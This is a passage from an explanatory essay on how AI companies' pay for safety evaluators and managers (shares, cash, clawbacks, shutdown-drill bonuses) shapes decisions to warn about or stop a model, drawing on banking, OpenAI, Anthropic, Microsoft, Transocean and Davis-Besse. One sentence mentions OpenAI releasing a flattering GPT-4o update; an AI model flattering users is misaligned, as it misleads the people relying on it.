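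The agents also underestimated how much their role affected their valuations. Those working for buyers thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. An employee who says that owning shares never affects their safety judgements may therefore believe it sincerely and be wrong.

The third experiment paid every agent a fixed $9 and varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged papers, and some first chatted with them about home towns and hobbies. The sellers' agents again gave much higher private valuations, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Getting to know the client made no significant difference. Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased than the rest, but the gap was small enough to be chance.

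These results count against Scholl's proposal. A cash-paid evaluator at an AI company resembles the agent on a fixed fee, who was still biased. Even when paid in cash, the evaluator would still work beside the people who built the model, share their hopes for it and report to the same managers.

But the experiments do not show that shares are harmless. The second had only 56 agents divided among six combinations of role and pay, or about nine in each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. Its bonuses were worth a few dollars, which is too little to infer how a person judges evidence when $8.6 million depends on it. The experiments support treating cash pay as one precaution among several, and giving at least as much attention to whom an evaluator works for.

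### Would anyone listen to a cash-paid evaluator?

Some critics of Scholl's proposal thought that evaluators should own shares so that giving a warning would cost them money. If an evaluator gives up $120,000 by warning of a risk, colleagues have reason to think the warning is sincere. The evaluator can also tell them that the delay is necessary even though it hurts everyone's shares, including the evaluator's own.

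The $120,000 at stake makes an evaluator's warning more believable, but it also makes the evaluator less likely to give one. Which effect matters more depends on where the company's process fails. Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares helps if the problem is that they keep quiet, but it does little, and might even weaken their case, if they speak up and managers ignore them. OpenAI had the latter problem when it released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts.

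A company can make the evaluator's sacrifice unnecessary by deciding in advance what it will do at each level of danger. The test result then triggers the response, whatever the evaluator has at stake. Such rules are hard to write for dangers nobody has seen yet, so managers will still sometimes have to decide how far to trust someone's judgement. The critic who raised the credibility argument still concluded that AI companies should pay evaluators in cash, given how those companies actually work.

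Many people outside the company suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to make them look powerful, and cannot easily tell whether a warning will raise or lower the share price. They can more easily trust an evaluator who owns no shares.

Separate pay might also lead engineers to see evaluators as a rival safety camp and stop telling them about problems. This would make evaluation harder, because evaluators depend on colleagues for information. But the experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that belonging to one side biases people's judgment, so the loyalty that makes engineers willing to talk may also make evaluators lenient. A company could reduce the risk that engineers will treat evaluators as outsiders by giving both groups the same status, access and total pay, and changing only the form of the evaluators' pay.

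### What banking regulators and the EU ask for

Banks have long had a similar conflict. A risk controller whose bonus depends on the profits of the traders he or she checks has a reason to let dangerous trades through. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, published principles on bank pay. One is that banks should pay risk-control staff independently of the business areas they oversee, and well enough to reflect the importance of their work. In standards issued later that year, the board added that banks should judge these staff mainly on how well they meet the goals of their control work.

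The banking principle does not forbid risk controllers from owning shares in their bank. One trading desk may have little effect on the share price of a large, diversified bank, so shares give the controller only a weak interest in that desk's profits. But an AI company may depend on a single family of models, in which case paying an evaluator in shares is much like paying a bonus tied to the product they check. The reasoning behind the banking principle then leads to something close to Scholl's proposal.

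The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses the issue only briefly. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. In Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people responsible for managing serious risks take a balanced approach to them. The measure lists seven possible signs of such a culture. One is that the company discourages excessive risk-taking and encourages unbiased assessment by setting incentives and giving its risk-assessment staff enough independence.

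The measure does not mention shares, and an operator could point to other items on the list, such as staff surveys or a ban on retaliation, while paying its evaluators entirely in equity. The Code is stricter about outsiders, defining an independent external evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the company. Regulators could apply part of this idea to staff evaluators, who depend on the company for their salaries but need not depend on its share price.

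### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

The best-known clash between an AI company's directors and its shareholding staff began on Friday 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. A non-profit then controlled OpenAI, and the independent directors held no stake in the business. Employees held units that entitled them to part of the profits and worked much like shares. They expected to be able to sell some of these units to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

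By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a largely new board, and the share sale later went ahead.

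Employees had an obvious financial reason to sign, but this does not show that they signed for the money. The board had explained little, many employees trusted Altman, and most feared that the company would collapse. Once several hundred colleagues had signed, refusing became uncomfortable. Microsoft had also said that it would match their pay, so they had less to lose by leaving. Altman owned no shares, as Fore noted, so their value cannot explain why he wanted to return.

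Almost everyone at OpenAI had some stake, so there was no comparable group without one. A better test would compare employees who stood to sell large stakes in the coming sale with recent recruits who could sell nothing. If both groups signed at the same rate and equally fast, money would look less important. The comparison would require OpenAI's own records.

A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. The crisis is therefore weak evidence of how staff would respond if directors halted a model because evaluators had found it dangerous.

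The episode did show that directors with no financial stake may be unable to enforce a decision if nearly all the staff oppose it. Paying a few evaluators in cash would not solve this, because the people whose cooperation the company needs would still own shares. Anthropic has a similar division. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, under the company's charter, "financially disinterested trustees" elect a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz reads the same document as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together.

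### Giving up shares in order to speak

Even vested shares can discourage people from criticising a company. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to handle powerful AI responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

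Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the term should not have been in its documents. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticise it. The threat may still have worked while it lasted, because the company had no reason to cancel the equity of anyone who signed and kept quiet.

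For an evaluator, such a term is worse than ordinary share pay, which lets employees speak and keep their shares once they have vested. Under OpenAI's old terms, the amount an employee could lose by speaking grew with every year of service. A company that moved its evaluators to cash would therefore also need to guarantee that they could keep the shares they already held. While the company was private, it would have to let former employees join share sales on equal terms, because it could still easily put pressure on owners who could not sell.

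Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over his fears about AI, after four months there. He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left with no shares, because Anthropic's start to vest after six months. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. The size of his grant is not public, but if it matched OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million a year, staying two more months would have brought him $750,000.

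His post announcing the resignation had more than 115 million views within days. That fits the argument that a costly warning attracts attention, although the attention may have been due more to his message that people building AI think it could kill everyone. Giving up the shares is evidence that he was sincere, but it does not make his forecast more accurate. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared competition would lead it to cut corners later.

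Axios contrasted him with researchers at other companies, particularly Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably after their shares had vested. Some of them may have waited for the money, but people also need time to form a view of their employer, and nobody can count the employees who had doubts and stayed.

Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's main rival. Nothing suggests that this influenced him, and his warning was about the whole industry. But skilled staff often move between these companies, and an evaluator who holds a rival's shares could profit from delaying their new employer's good model. A rule that evaluators take their pay in cash would also have to cover the shares they bring from earlier jobs.

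## How can pay reward a manager for a shutdown that works?

A risk evaluator can only give a warning. A manager usually has to act on it, and that manager's pay may rise with the sales or share price of the company that sells the system. The same manager decides how much staff time goes into keeping the off switch working. An operator that wants pay to improve safety therefore has to reward both readiness, meaning a shutdown that works when someone tries it, and the decision to shut down when a warning comes. A payment that encourages one may not encourage the other.

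### What a stop costs the manager

Suppose a manager holds $10 million of the company's shares. Engineers report a fault that has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, which would cut the share price by 60%. Stopping the system to fix the fault would remove the danger but cut the price by 3%.

| | Fall in share price | Chance | Manager's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3% | Certain | $300,000 |
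| Run on | 60% | 2% | $120,000 |

The manager is $180,000 better off leaving the system running, and would gain by stopping it only if the chance of a disaster exceeded 5%. To change the decision, the company has to make a stop cost the manager less or a disaster cost the manager more. Several pay designs do one or the other, but a bonus for successful drills does neither.

| Design | When it changes the manager's pay | Effect on readiness | Effect on the decision to stop |
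|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-harmless guarantee | After a stop made in good faith | Slight | Strong |
| Deferred pay and clawback | After a disaster | Slight | Strong only if the sum is very large |
| Pay held as company debt | When the company cannot pay its debts | Slight | Strong only if a disaster could bankrupt the company |
| Penalty for ignoring a warning | When an audit finds the ignored warning | Slight | Strong if audits are frequent |
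| Drill bonus | After each successful test | Strong | None |

### Making a stop cheaper

A hold-harmless guarantee is a promise that nobody's pay or career will suffer from a stop made in good faith. In the example, a payment of $180,000 after the stop would leave the manager equally well off whether or not they stopped the system, and slightly more would make stopping the better choice financially. If the company kept its promise in full by replacing the whole $300,000, the manager would be $120,000 better off stopping.

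Full compensation would make managers too willing to stop the system, because a manager who loses nothing by stopping gains by avoiding even a tiny danger. The company would then bear a 3% fall in its value to remove a risk of one in ten thousand. A partial payment avoids this. If the company offers $180,000, the manager still bears $120,000 of the cost of a stop and so has no financial reason to stop for a risk below 2%. An offer of $240,000 would lower that threshold to 1%. The board can therefore choose a payment that matches the level of danger at which it wants the system off. It would have to fix the sum in advance, since nobody can say afterwards how much of a day's fall in the share price was due to the stop.

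The guarantee also has to cover bonuses. If a manager's bonus depends on annual sales, the company can lower the target in proportion to the days lost, by 3.8% for a 14-day stop. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before a launch the board should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including its effects on cash, sales forecasts and compensation. This would show which managers stand to lose money from a pause while there is still time to change their contracts.

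Careers are harder to protect, because a manager who loses a promotion two years after an unpopular stop can rarely prove the connection. The words "in good faith" also create uncertainty. Someone has to decide afterwards whether the stop qualified, and a manager who expects a hostile review will trust the promise less. A clearer rule would protect any stop for which the manager had recorded the warning that prompted it, except in cases of fraud, such as betting against the company's shares beforehand.

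### Making a disaster more expensive

The company can instead use deferred pay, holding back part of a manager's pay for several years and canceling it if a disaster happens in that time. The disaster in the example has only a 2% chance of happening, so the manager must stand to lose $9 million for the expected loss to match a guaranteed gain of $180,000.

The manager's existing shares cannot cover the $9 million. After a 60% fall they would be worth $4 million, and if the company took all of them, the expected loss from keeping the system running would rise only to $200,000, less than the $300,000 the manager would lose by stopping it. Granting more deferred shares would widen that gap. Each additional $1 million of shares would lose $30,000 in a stop, while the expected loss from a disaster would rise by only $20,000 even if the company cancelled the entire grant. The company would therefore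 need to hold back the $9 million, nearly as much as the manager's $10 million in shares, in a form that keeps its value when the system stops, such as cash.

The figure also holds only if the company always traces a disaster to the manager's decision and cancels the pay. If it did so only half the time, the forfeiture would have to be $18 million, and if it did so one time in ten, $90 million. A hold-harmless payment reduces these sums quickly because it leaves a smaller gap for the forfeiture to offset.

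| Payment after a stop in good faith | Forfeiture needed if the company traces every disaster | If it traces half | If it traces a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9 million | $18 million | $90 million |
| $100,000 | $4 million | $8 million | $40 million |
| $150,000 | $1.5 million | $3 million | $15 million |
| $180,000 | None | None | None |

Clawback lets a company recover pay from further back, including money the manager has already received, but it is harder to carry out because the manager may have spent the money or may fight the claim in court. The US bank Wells Fargo both cancelled and clawed back pay after its staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. In September 2016 its board cancelled $41 million of unvested shares held by the chief executive, John Stumpf, and the following April it took back about $28 million that he had already received. The Los Angeles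 Times had reported on the pressure behind the bank's sales practices in 2013, but Stumpf lost none of this pay until nearly three years later.

A company could cancel a manager's pay whenever an audit found that the manager had ignored a serious warning, whether or not any harm followed. If audits caught half of the ignored warnings, a penalty of $360,000 would close the gap, compared with $18 million for a forfeiture that followed half of all disasters. This is the smallest penalty of all the deterrents because it would apply to half of the ignored warnings instead of one in a hundred.

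Sharma similarly advises boards that any override should name the person who decided on it and record the reasons before release, and that unauthorised overrides should have clear consequences. But if a manager loses money only after a formal warning, the manager has a reason to discourage engineers from writing one, or to ask them to call it an observation. The pay rule would need to define a warning by something the manager does not control, such as a test result above a set level.

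### Paying managers in company debt

A company can also promise its manager a fixed sum to be paid years later, much like a bond. The sum doesn't grow if the company does very well, but the manager can lose it if the company cannot pay, so economists have long suggested this kind of pay as a way to make managers more careful.

If the manager in the example held $10 million of the company's debt instead of shares, a stop that cut the share price by 3% would cost the manager almost nothing, which removes most of the reason to keep the system running. But a disaster that cut the share price by 60% might still leave the company able to pay its debts. If the disaster cut the value of the debt by 10%, the manager's expected loss from keeping the system running would be $20,000, which is a very small reason to stop it.

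Debt is a much weaker incentive for a manager who also keeps the $10 million in shares, and it would take $90 million of it to close the $180,000 gap. Far less debt is needed if a disaster would bankrupt the company. The shares would lose all their value, which narrows the gap to $100,000, and if the debt lost 90% of its value, about $5.6 million of it would close that gap. Debt pay is therefore useful against accidents that would destroy the operator, but much less so when the operator survives and outsiders bear most of the harm.

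A company can write a different trigger into the contract. In 2013 the Swiss bank UBS began paying part of its senior staff's bonuses in notional bonds that become worthless if the bank's capital falls below a set level, which can happen well before bankruptcy. An AI operator could issue similar bonds that lose their value after a serious incident, as defined by a regulator. In practice these bonds would be deferred cash with interest, and the calculation would again give $9 million.

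### Paying for successful drills

None of these arrangements gives a manager much reason to keep the off switch working, just as a fine barely large enough to make an operator stop does not lead the operator to pay for upkeep. Even doubling the $9 million forfeiture would leave the manager only $180,000 better off stopping. If such warnings come once in twenty years, that averages $9,000 a year, and few managers would take engineers off a new product to repair a shutdown mechanism for that amount.

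An operator can reward a manager directly for a working shutdown by paying a bonus for passing a drill. For example, the manager could receive a $200,000 annual bonus only if the staff on duty can shut the system down within 15 minutes and later restart it safely. Someone outside the team would choose the date and give no notice. A manager whose team fails the drill loses the bonus that year, while there is still time to repair the fault. Most operators would first have to start running drills, because few respondents to ISACA's poll reported regular tests.

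The drill should copy the conditions of a real emergency. If the rules let a night-shift engineer stop the system alone, that engineer should do it in the drill, without the manager in the room. For a system that customers depend on, the drill might cut off only a small share of them and move their work to a backup, because a full shutdown would interrupt everyone. Someone other than the manager has to run the drills and report the results, since managers in hazardous industries have found ways to improve a safety score without improving safety.

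The drill bonus has no effect on what the manager does when a real warning arrives, because the manager keeps it either way and is still $180,000 better off leaving the system running. Paying the same $200,000 for each real stop would reward false alarms. If a needless stop cut the share price by 3%, a manager with $1 million in shares would lose $30,000 but gain $170,000 overall. A company is therefore better off paying a bonus for readiness and limiting its payments for real stops to what the manager would otherwise lose.

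### Bank chiefs before 2008

Banks offer the best evidence on whether the risk of large personal losses makes managers careful. Before the financial crisis, many bank chiefs held shares and options worth several times their annual pay, so they stood to lose heavily if their bank collapsed. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009) found no evidence that large US banks did better in the crisis when their chiefs' interests were closer to those of shareholders. They found some evidence that these banks did worse, in both share returns and return on equity.

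The bank chiefs did not reduce their holdings before or during the crisis, and there was no sign that they had hedged against a fall, so they lost extremely large sums. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks whose chiefs received more option pay, or a larger part of their pay as cash bonuses, did not perform worse, contrary to popular explanations that had blamed bonuses and share options for the crisis.

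The chiefs would presumably have sold if they had seen the crash coming. This suggests a limit to forfeiture, because the threat of losing $9 million won't influence a manager who believes there is no danger. The manager in the example had a report in which engineers put the chance at 2%. Forfeiture may work in that case but fail where nobody has looked for the fault, or where the manager sincerely rejects the estimate.

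In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann studied what the top five executives at each of two investment banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, had earned before the banks failed. Between 2000 and 2008, the Bear Stearns executives took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, and the Lehman executives about $1 billion. Both sums were well above the value of the shares the executives had held at the start of the period. They lost a great deal when their banks collapsed but still finished far ahead.

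The two studies are compatible. An executive can sell $15 million of shares during the good years without expecting a crash, suffer a huge loss of $10 million when it comes, and still have made money from the risky years. Bebchuk and colleagues wrote that the possibility that pay caused the risk-taking "should not be dismissed but rather taken seriously", but they did not claim to have proved it. They studied two banks that failed and did not compare them with banks whose executives had cashed out less.

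Bhagat and Bolton (2011) tested two competing views of executive pay in a study of fourteen large financial institutions. Their results mostly supported what they called the "Managerial Incentives Hypothesis", the view that pay led executives to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. They proposed paying bonuses only in shares and options that executives could not cash in until two to four years after leaving the job.

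A lock-up on shares would have stopped Lehman's executives from taking out so much money before the collapse, but it would not change the decision of the manager with $10 million in shares. That manager would still be exposed to both the 60% fall from a disaster and the 3% fall from stopping, so stopping would make financial sense only if the chance of disaster were above 5%. Long-held shares protect shareholders from managers who cash out early. To protect people outside the company, the manager's penalty must rise with the harm, and stopping must not cost the manager money.

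### Why the UK shortened its waiting period

After the 2008 financial crisis, UK regulators required banks to defer a large part of senior staff's bonuses. From 2015 they also required banks to be able to claw back a bonus for at least seven years after awarding it. The most senior managers had to wait seven years for the last of their deferred pay, and received none of it until the third year. In October 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, cut the seven-year wait to four and let these managers receive the first instalment after one year.

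The regulators wanted to make the UK more competitive. Their rules had been stricter than those of other large financial centres, and banks complained that this made it harder to recruit senior staff. The regulators thought four years would still be long enough to tie bonuses to the results of the decisions they rewarded.

How much the change weakened deterrence depends on how managers value money they will receive years later. Suppose a disaster is equally likely at any time in the next ten years, and the bank pays the whole deferred sum at the end of the waiting period. A seven-year wait covers 70% of the risk, so the forfeiture in the example would have to be about $12.9 million. A four-year wait covers only 40%, so the forfeiture would have to be $22.5 million.

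But a manager who discounts future money by 20% a year values a dollar due in seven years at 28 cents, and one due in four years at 48 cents. For this manager the two effects almost exactly cancel out, so the four-year wait deters about as well as the seven-year one. A more patient manager, with a discount rate of 5% a year, would find the seven-year threat about 50% stronger. Regulators who lengthen the wait also have to expect staff to ask for higher salaries to make up for it, and a bank cannot cancel salaries after a disaster.

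For AI, how long a manager's pay should be deferred depends on the danger. An attack on banks' payment systems would be obvious within days, so even a one-year deferral would cover it. If thieves copied a model because a manager had refused to isolate it, the harm might appear only years later, after the manager had received the deferred pay and changed employers.

Harris, Mercieca, Soane and Tanaka tested how bonus rules affect risk-taking in a laboratory experiment published by the Bank of England in 2018. Volunteers chose between investments of different risk under several kinds of bonus. Those whose bonus was capped, or who could lose it after a bad result, took less risk than those whose bonus rose with their returns without these limits. The effect weakened or disappeared when volunteers had to reach a high performance target to earn any bonus.

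The stakes in a laboratory are small, but the same effect is plausible in a company. If a product manager will miss the year's target and lose the bonus by delaying a launch, the threat of cancelling that bonus later gives the manager little reason to delay. An operator that adds a forfeiture rule but keeps an ambitious launch target may therefore get much less caution than it expects.

### Microsoft's security bonus

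Microsoft, which sells AI models and services through its cloud business, has applied a related idea to security. In May 2024, a month after a US government review board blamed the company's poor security for a serious intrusion by Chinese hackers, Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. That year its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked Microsoft's board to reduce his cash bonus because of the company's security failures, and the board cut it from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, because most of it came in shares.

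A formal link began in the following financial year, which ran to June 2025. Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), its annual report to shareholders on pay and voting, shows that security counted for 10% of Nadella's cash bonus. The independent directors scored his security work at 140% of target, out of a possible 200%. This was the lowest of his three scores for operational performance, below 160% for products, customers and stakeholders and 155% for culture.

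The security part of Nadella's bonus was small beside the rest of his pay. His target cash bonus was three times his salary, or $7.5 million, so the security part was worth $750,000 at target and $1.05 million at the score he received. His target share award was $50 million and depended on four measures, all of revenue growth. A 2.1% reduction in that award would cost him as much as the entire security payment. Revenue and operating income decided another 70% of the cash bonus. If a security measure would noticeably reduce cloud sales, Nadella would earn more by protecting the sales.

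The directors also based the score more on effort than on results. Their reasons included assigning the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security, making measurable progress in six areas of work, and helping more than 700 rural hospitals. This work may well have made customers safer, but the published reasons do not include the number of successful intrusions or how quickly staff contained them. In July 2025, weeks after the scoring period ended, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software. A single incident does not show that the bonus failed, since the company might have suffered more incidents without it.

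A shutdown bonus would fit into this arrangement fairly easily. Microsoft's list of possible security measures already includes faster automated response to attacks, which is close to shutdown readiness. Directors could add the result of an unannounced test of whether staff can shut down an AI service, and give it enough weight to matter. Microsoft's clawback policy would need a larger change, because it covers only restated accounts and misconduct. It probably wouldn't apply to an executive who considered a warning carefully but wrongly decided to keep a system running.

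The next year's pay suggests that ordinary business performance counts for much more. Nadella's package fell by about 6%, to $90.6 million, partly because his cash bonus shrank after revenue from Xbox content dropped by 5% (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*).

### Executive pay at Anthropic and SpaceX

Anthropic first disclosed its leaders' pay in detail in its October 2026 share prospectus. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, received $18 million for 2025, mostly in shares and options, and its president, Daniela Amodei, received $16.4 million. Working from an early version of the filing, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* that some of the share units promised to them for 2026 depended on their staying with the company and others on the stock-market listing.

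According to Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, each of the two received about 2.4 million share units in February and another 537,000 in July. The units pay out every quarter over several years after the listing, if the holder still works there. Neither Gerut nor Stanciuc mentions any pay that depends on safety, a successful shutdown test or the handling of a warning. There is so far no public sign that any AI developer ties executive pay to these, though a company could do so in a private contract or through a small part of a bonus that journalists would have little reason to report.

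*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives an offer price of $83, which made each set of share units from 2026 worth about $244 million. A 3% fall in the share price after a stop would reduce that by $7.3 million, more than five times the holder's annual salary of $1.4 million. The part that depended on the listing created a more immediate conflict, because until the shares began trading in November, any stop serious enough to delay the sale would also have delayed the executives' pay.

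The founders' existing stakes are far larger. Each founder held between 231 million and 244 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. With the percentages from the manager's example, a founder would gain $360 million by keeping the system running, and a forfeiture would have to reach $18 billion to offset that. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity, but the pledges are not legally binding. A founder who counted only the 20% they would keep would still gain $72 million.

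These stakes matter because, as Sharma notes, Anthropic's policy makes Dario Amodei one of the two people who decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The other is the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the company's safety policy. Amodei still delayed the training of Anthropic's next model in November, so a large shareholding does not make such a decision impossible.

US stock-exchange rules already require listed companies to recover some executive pay, but only if the company has to correct its accounts. The rule covers bonuses based on financial results, not share units that vest because an executive stayed in the job. A disaster caused by an AI system usually wouldn't trigger recovery, because last year's accounts would still be correct.

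SpaceX, which also has an AI business, gave its chief executive, Elon Musk, 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards in the months before its listing in June 2026. Both awards depend on the company's market value, and Gerut reports that one also requires a human colony on Mars and the other data centres in space. These conditions reward enormous growth, but they also show that a board can tie an executive's pay to a technical achievement as well as to money. A board could also tie pay to whether staff can shut down a model in 15 minutes, which is much easier to check than whether people have settled on Mars.

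## What happened when hazardous industries paid for safety and for output?

A bonus for a working shutdown is only as useful as the test of whether the manager has earned it. For decades, oil drillers, nuclear plants and factories have paid people for both safety and output, and some of their tests failed badly. Economists described the main danger before the best-known failures.

### Two tasks, only one of them measured

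*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is about jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the worker's duties. One example is teaching. Critics of tying teachers' pay to pupils' test scores feared that teachers would neglect what the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. An engineering manager at an AI company is in a similar position if new features raise the manager's bonus and nobody checks that the off switch works.

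Call the worker's effort on output *t₁* and the effort on safety *t₂*. The employer can measure only output, with some random error *ε*, and pays a wage *w* based on that measure:

*x = t₁ + ε*

*w = αx + β*

Here *β* is a fixed salary and *α* is the extra pay for each unit of measured output. In the simplest version, the worker's tiredness depends only on total effort, *t₁ + t₂*. An hour on safety is then as tiring as an hour on output but earns no extra pay. If *α* is above zero, a worker who cares only about pay and effort spends no time on safety.

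The employer can avoid this by setting *α* to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work for a fixed salary, because up to a point they don't mind working. The worker then gains nothing by favouring output, and will divide that effort as the employer asks. If the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, a fixed salary is the best contract of this form, even for a worker who does not mind risk.

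Usually the two tasks compete less completely, and some reward for output makes sense. If the employer can measure output exactly, the best reward is

*α = B₁ − kB₂*

where *B₁* is the value to the employer of another hour on output, *B₂* is the value of another hour on safety, and *k* is the amount of safety work lost for each extra hour on output. Suppose an hour on output is worth $100, an hour on safety is worth $200, and each extra hour on output displaces 0.4 hours of safety work. The employer should then pay $20 for the hour of output, not $100. If it displaces half an hour, the best reward is zero. When the measure of output is unreliable and the worker dislikes risk, the reward should be smaller still.

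Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving one employee the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another employee the rest, with flatter pay. An AI operator could likewise put a team with no sales target in charge of the off switch.

The prediction depends on *k*. If safety work makes output easier, *k* is negative, and the employer should reward output more generously. The theory also assumes that nobody measures safety. Many hazardous businesses do measure it, though often badly.

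### Transocean's safety bonus for 2010

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. The explosion killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees, and oil flowed from the well for months. The company still paid its executives part of their safety bonus for that year.

Transocean based a quarter of its annual cash bonus on safety, half on a measure of cash flow, and the rest on two other business goals, according to its amended annual report, *Form 10-K/A* (2011). Half of the safety part depended on the number of injuries and illnesses that needed more than minor first aid, per 200,000 hours worked. The other half depended on a "potential severity" rate, which scored each incident by how bad it could have been.

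| Year | Recordable injury rate | Potential severity rate | Deaths | Safety bonus paid, as share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 34.0 (43.5 by the later method) | 2 | 0% |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 | 0% |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 | 67.4% |

Both rates improved in 2010 because the deaths barely affected them. Transocean's staff worked 40.4 million hours that year, so an injury rate of 0.74 means about 150 recorded cases. A death counted as one case, as did a cut that needed stitches. Without the nine deaths, the rate would have been about 0.70.

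The severity score weighted deaths more heavily than cuts, but not heavily enough. An incident that could have killed someone scored 30 points, and one that needed only minor first aid scored 1. The company's incidents totaled 7,133 points. Even if the company had scored each of the nine deaths separately, they would have contributed 270 points, less than 4% of the total.

The formula therefore gave a safety payment of 115% of target. The chief executive, Steven Newman, proposed paying nothing for the injury rate because of the deaths, and the directors agreed. They still paid for the severity rate, so the safety payment was 67.4% of target. Newman, whose salary and target bonus were both $900,000, received about $150,000 for safety. After public criticism, the executives gave their safety bonuses to the victims' families, adding $250,000 to a memorial fund, according to SkyTruth's *Transocean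 Donates Bonuses to Victim’s Families* (2011).

Transocean had told its shareholders that it had achieved "an exemplary statistical safety record" despite the deaths. The US Securities and Exchange Commission asked it to justify the phrase (Transocean, 2011), and the company then published the details of its formula.

The rates could not show whether the rig could control a well in an emergency. The Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the sea floor, was supposed to seal the well but failed. On the day of the explosion, managers from Transocean and its customer BP were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work.

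A manager who wanted a larger bonus had more to gain from preventing small injuries than from an extra test of the blowout preventer. About 15 fewer recorded cases across the company would have improved the injury rate by 10%, enough to raise the payment for that half of the safety measure from 100% to 150% of target. The extra test would have earned nothing in almost any year. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem, but here the measured and unmeasured tasks were both safety work.

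The case is strong evidence only that a company can improve its injury figures while a much larger danger goes unchecked. Preventing ordinary injuries is still worthwhile. The case does not prove that the bonus caused the disaster, which happened before the bonus was paid. Safety was also a small part of executives' pay, and several companies made mistakes on the well.

The directors used their judgement to correct the formula, but inconsistently. In 2009, after four employees died in separate regions within a short time, they cancelled the executives' whole cash bonus. A year later, after nine deaths in one accident, they paid two-thirds of the safety part of the bonus. Executives could not have predicted how much a disaster would cost them.

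### The delayed inspection at Davis-Besse

The operator of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, faced a problem closer to that of an AI operator deciding whether to stop. In 2001, inspectors found cracked tubes on top of the reactor at another plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US nuclear plants, asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect them by 31 December or explain why the reactors were safe without an inspection. A thorough inspection required shutting the reactor down.

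FirstEnergy, the owner, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut the reactor down for refuelling. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes what followed. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant but compromised on mid-February. In March, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Acid from the cooling water had eaten through six inches of steel, leaving a lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

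FirstEnergy's own investigators blamed a production focus established by management, together with a habit of doing the minimum regulators required. They also noted that bonuses for senior managers rewarded production more than safety. These findings fit the two-task model, but they do not show how much the bonuses mattered. Staff had other reasons to leave the reactor running. According to NEI Magazine, they believed that leaks from these tubes were unlikely and that older plants would have the problem first. The NRC replied that their real attitude had been that it "can't happen".

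The company needed the NRC's permission to restart, so it had a reason to admit the faults the regulator expected to hear about. But the admission was costly, and other evidence supports it. Electricity Forum's *FirstEnergy finds cracks in head nozzles* reports that FirstEnergy paid a $28 million fine and conceded that employees had misled government inspectors.

The two-year shutdown that followed cost the company more than $600 million. Most of the cost did not come from the six-week delay, because the acid had probably been eroding the lid for several years. Spending money earlier on cleaning and inspection would have been far more valuable. If a proper cleaning during the refuelling stop in 2000 had cost $5 million, including lost sales, it would have paid for itself by reducing the chance of a $600 million loss by one in 120. But a manager whose bonus depended on that year's output would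 have counted the $5 million and ignored most of the later loss.

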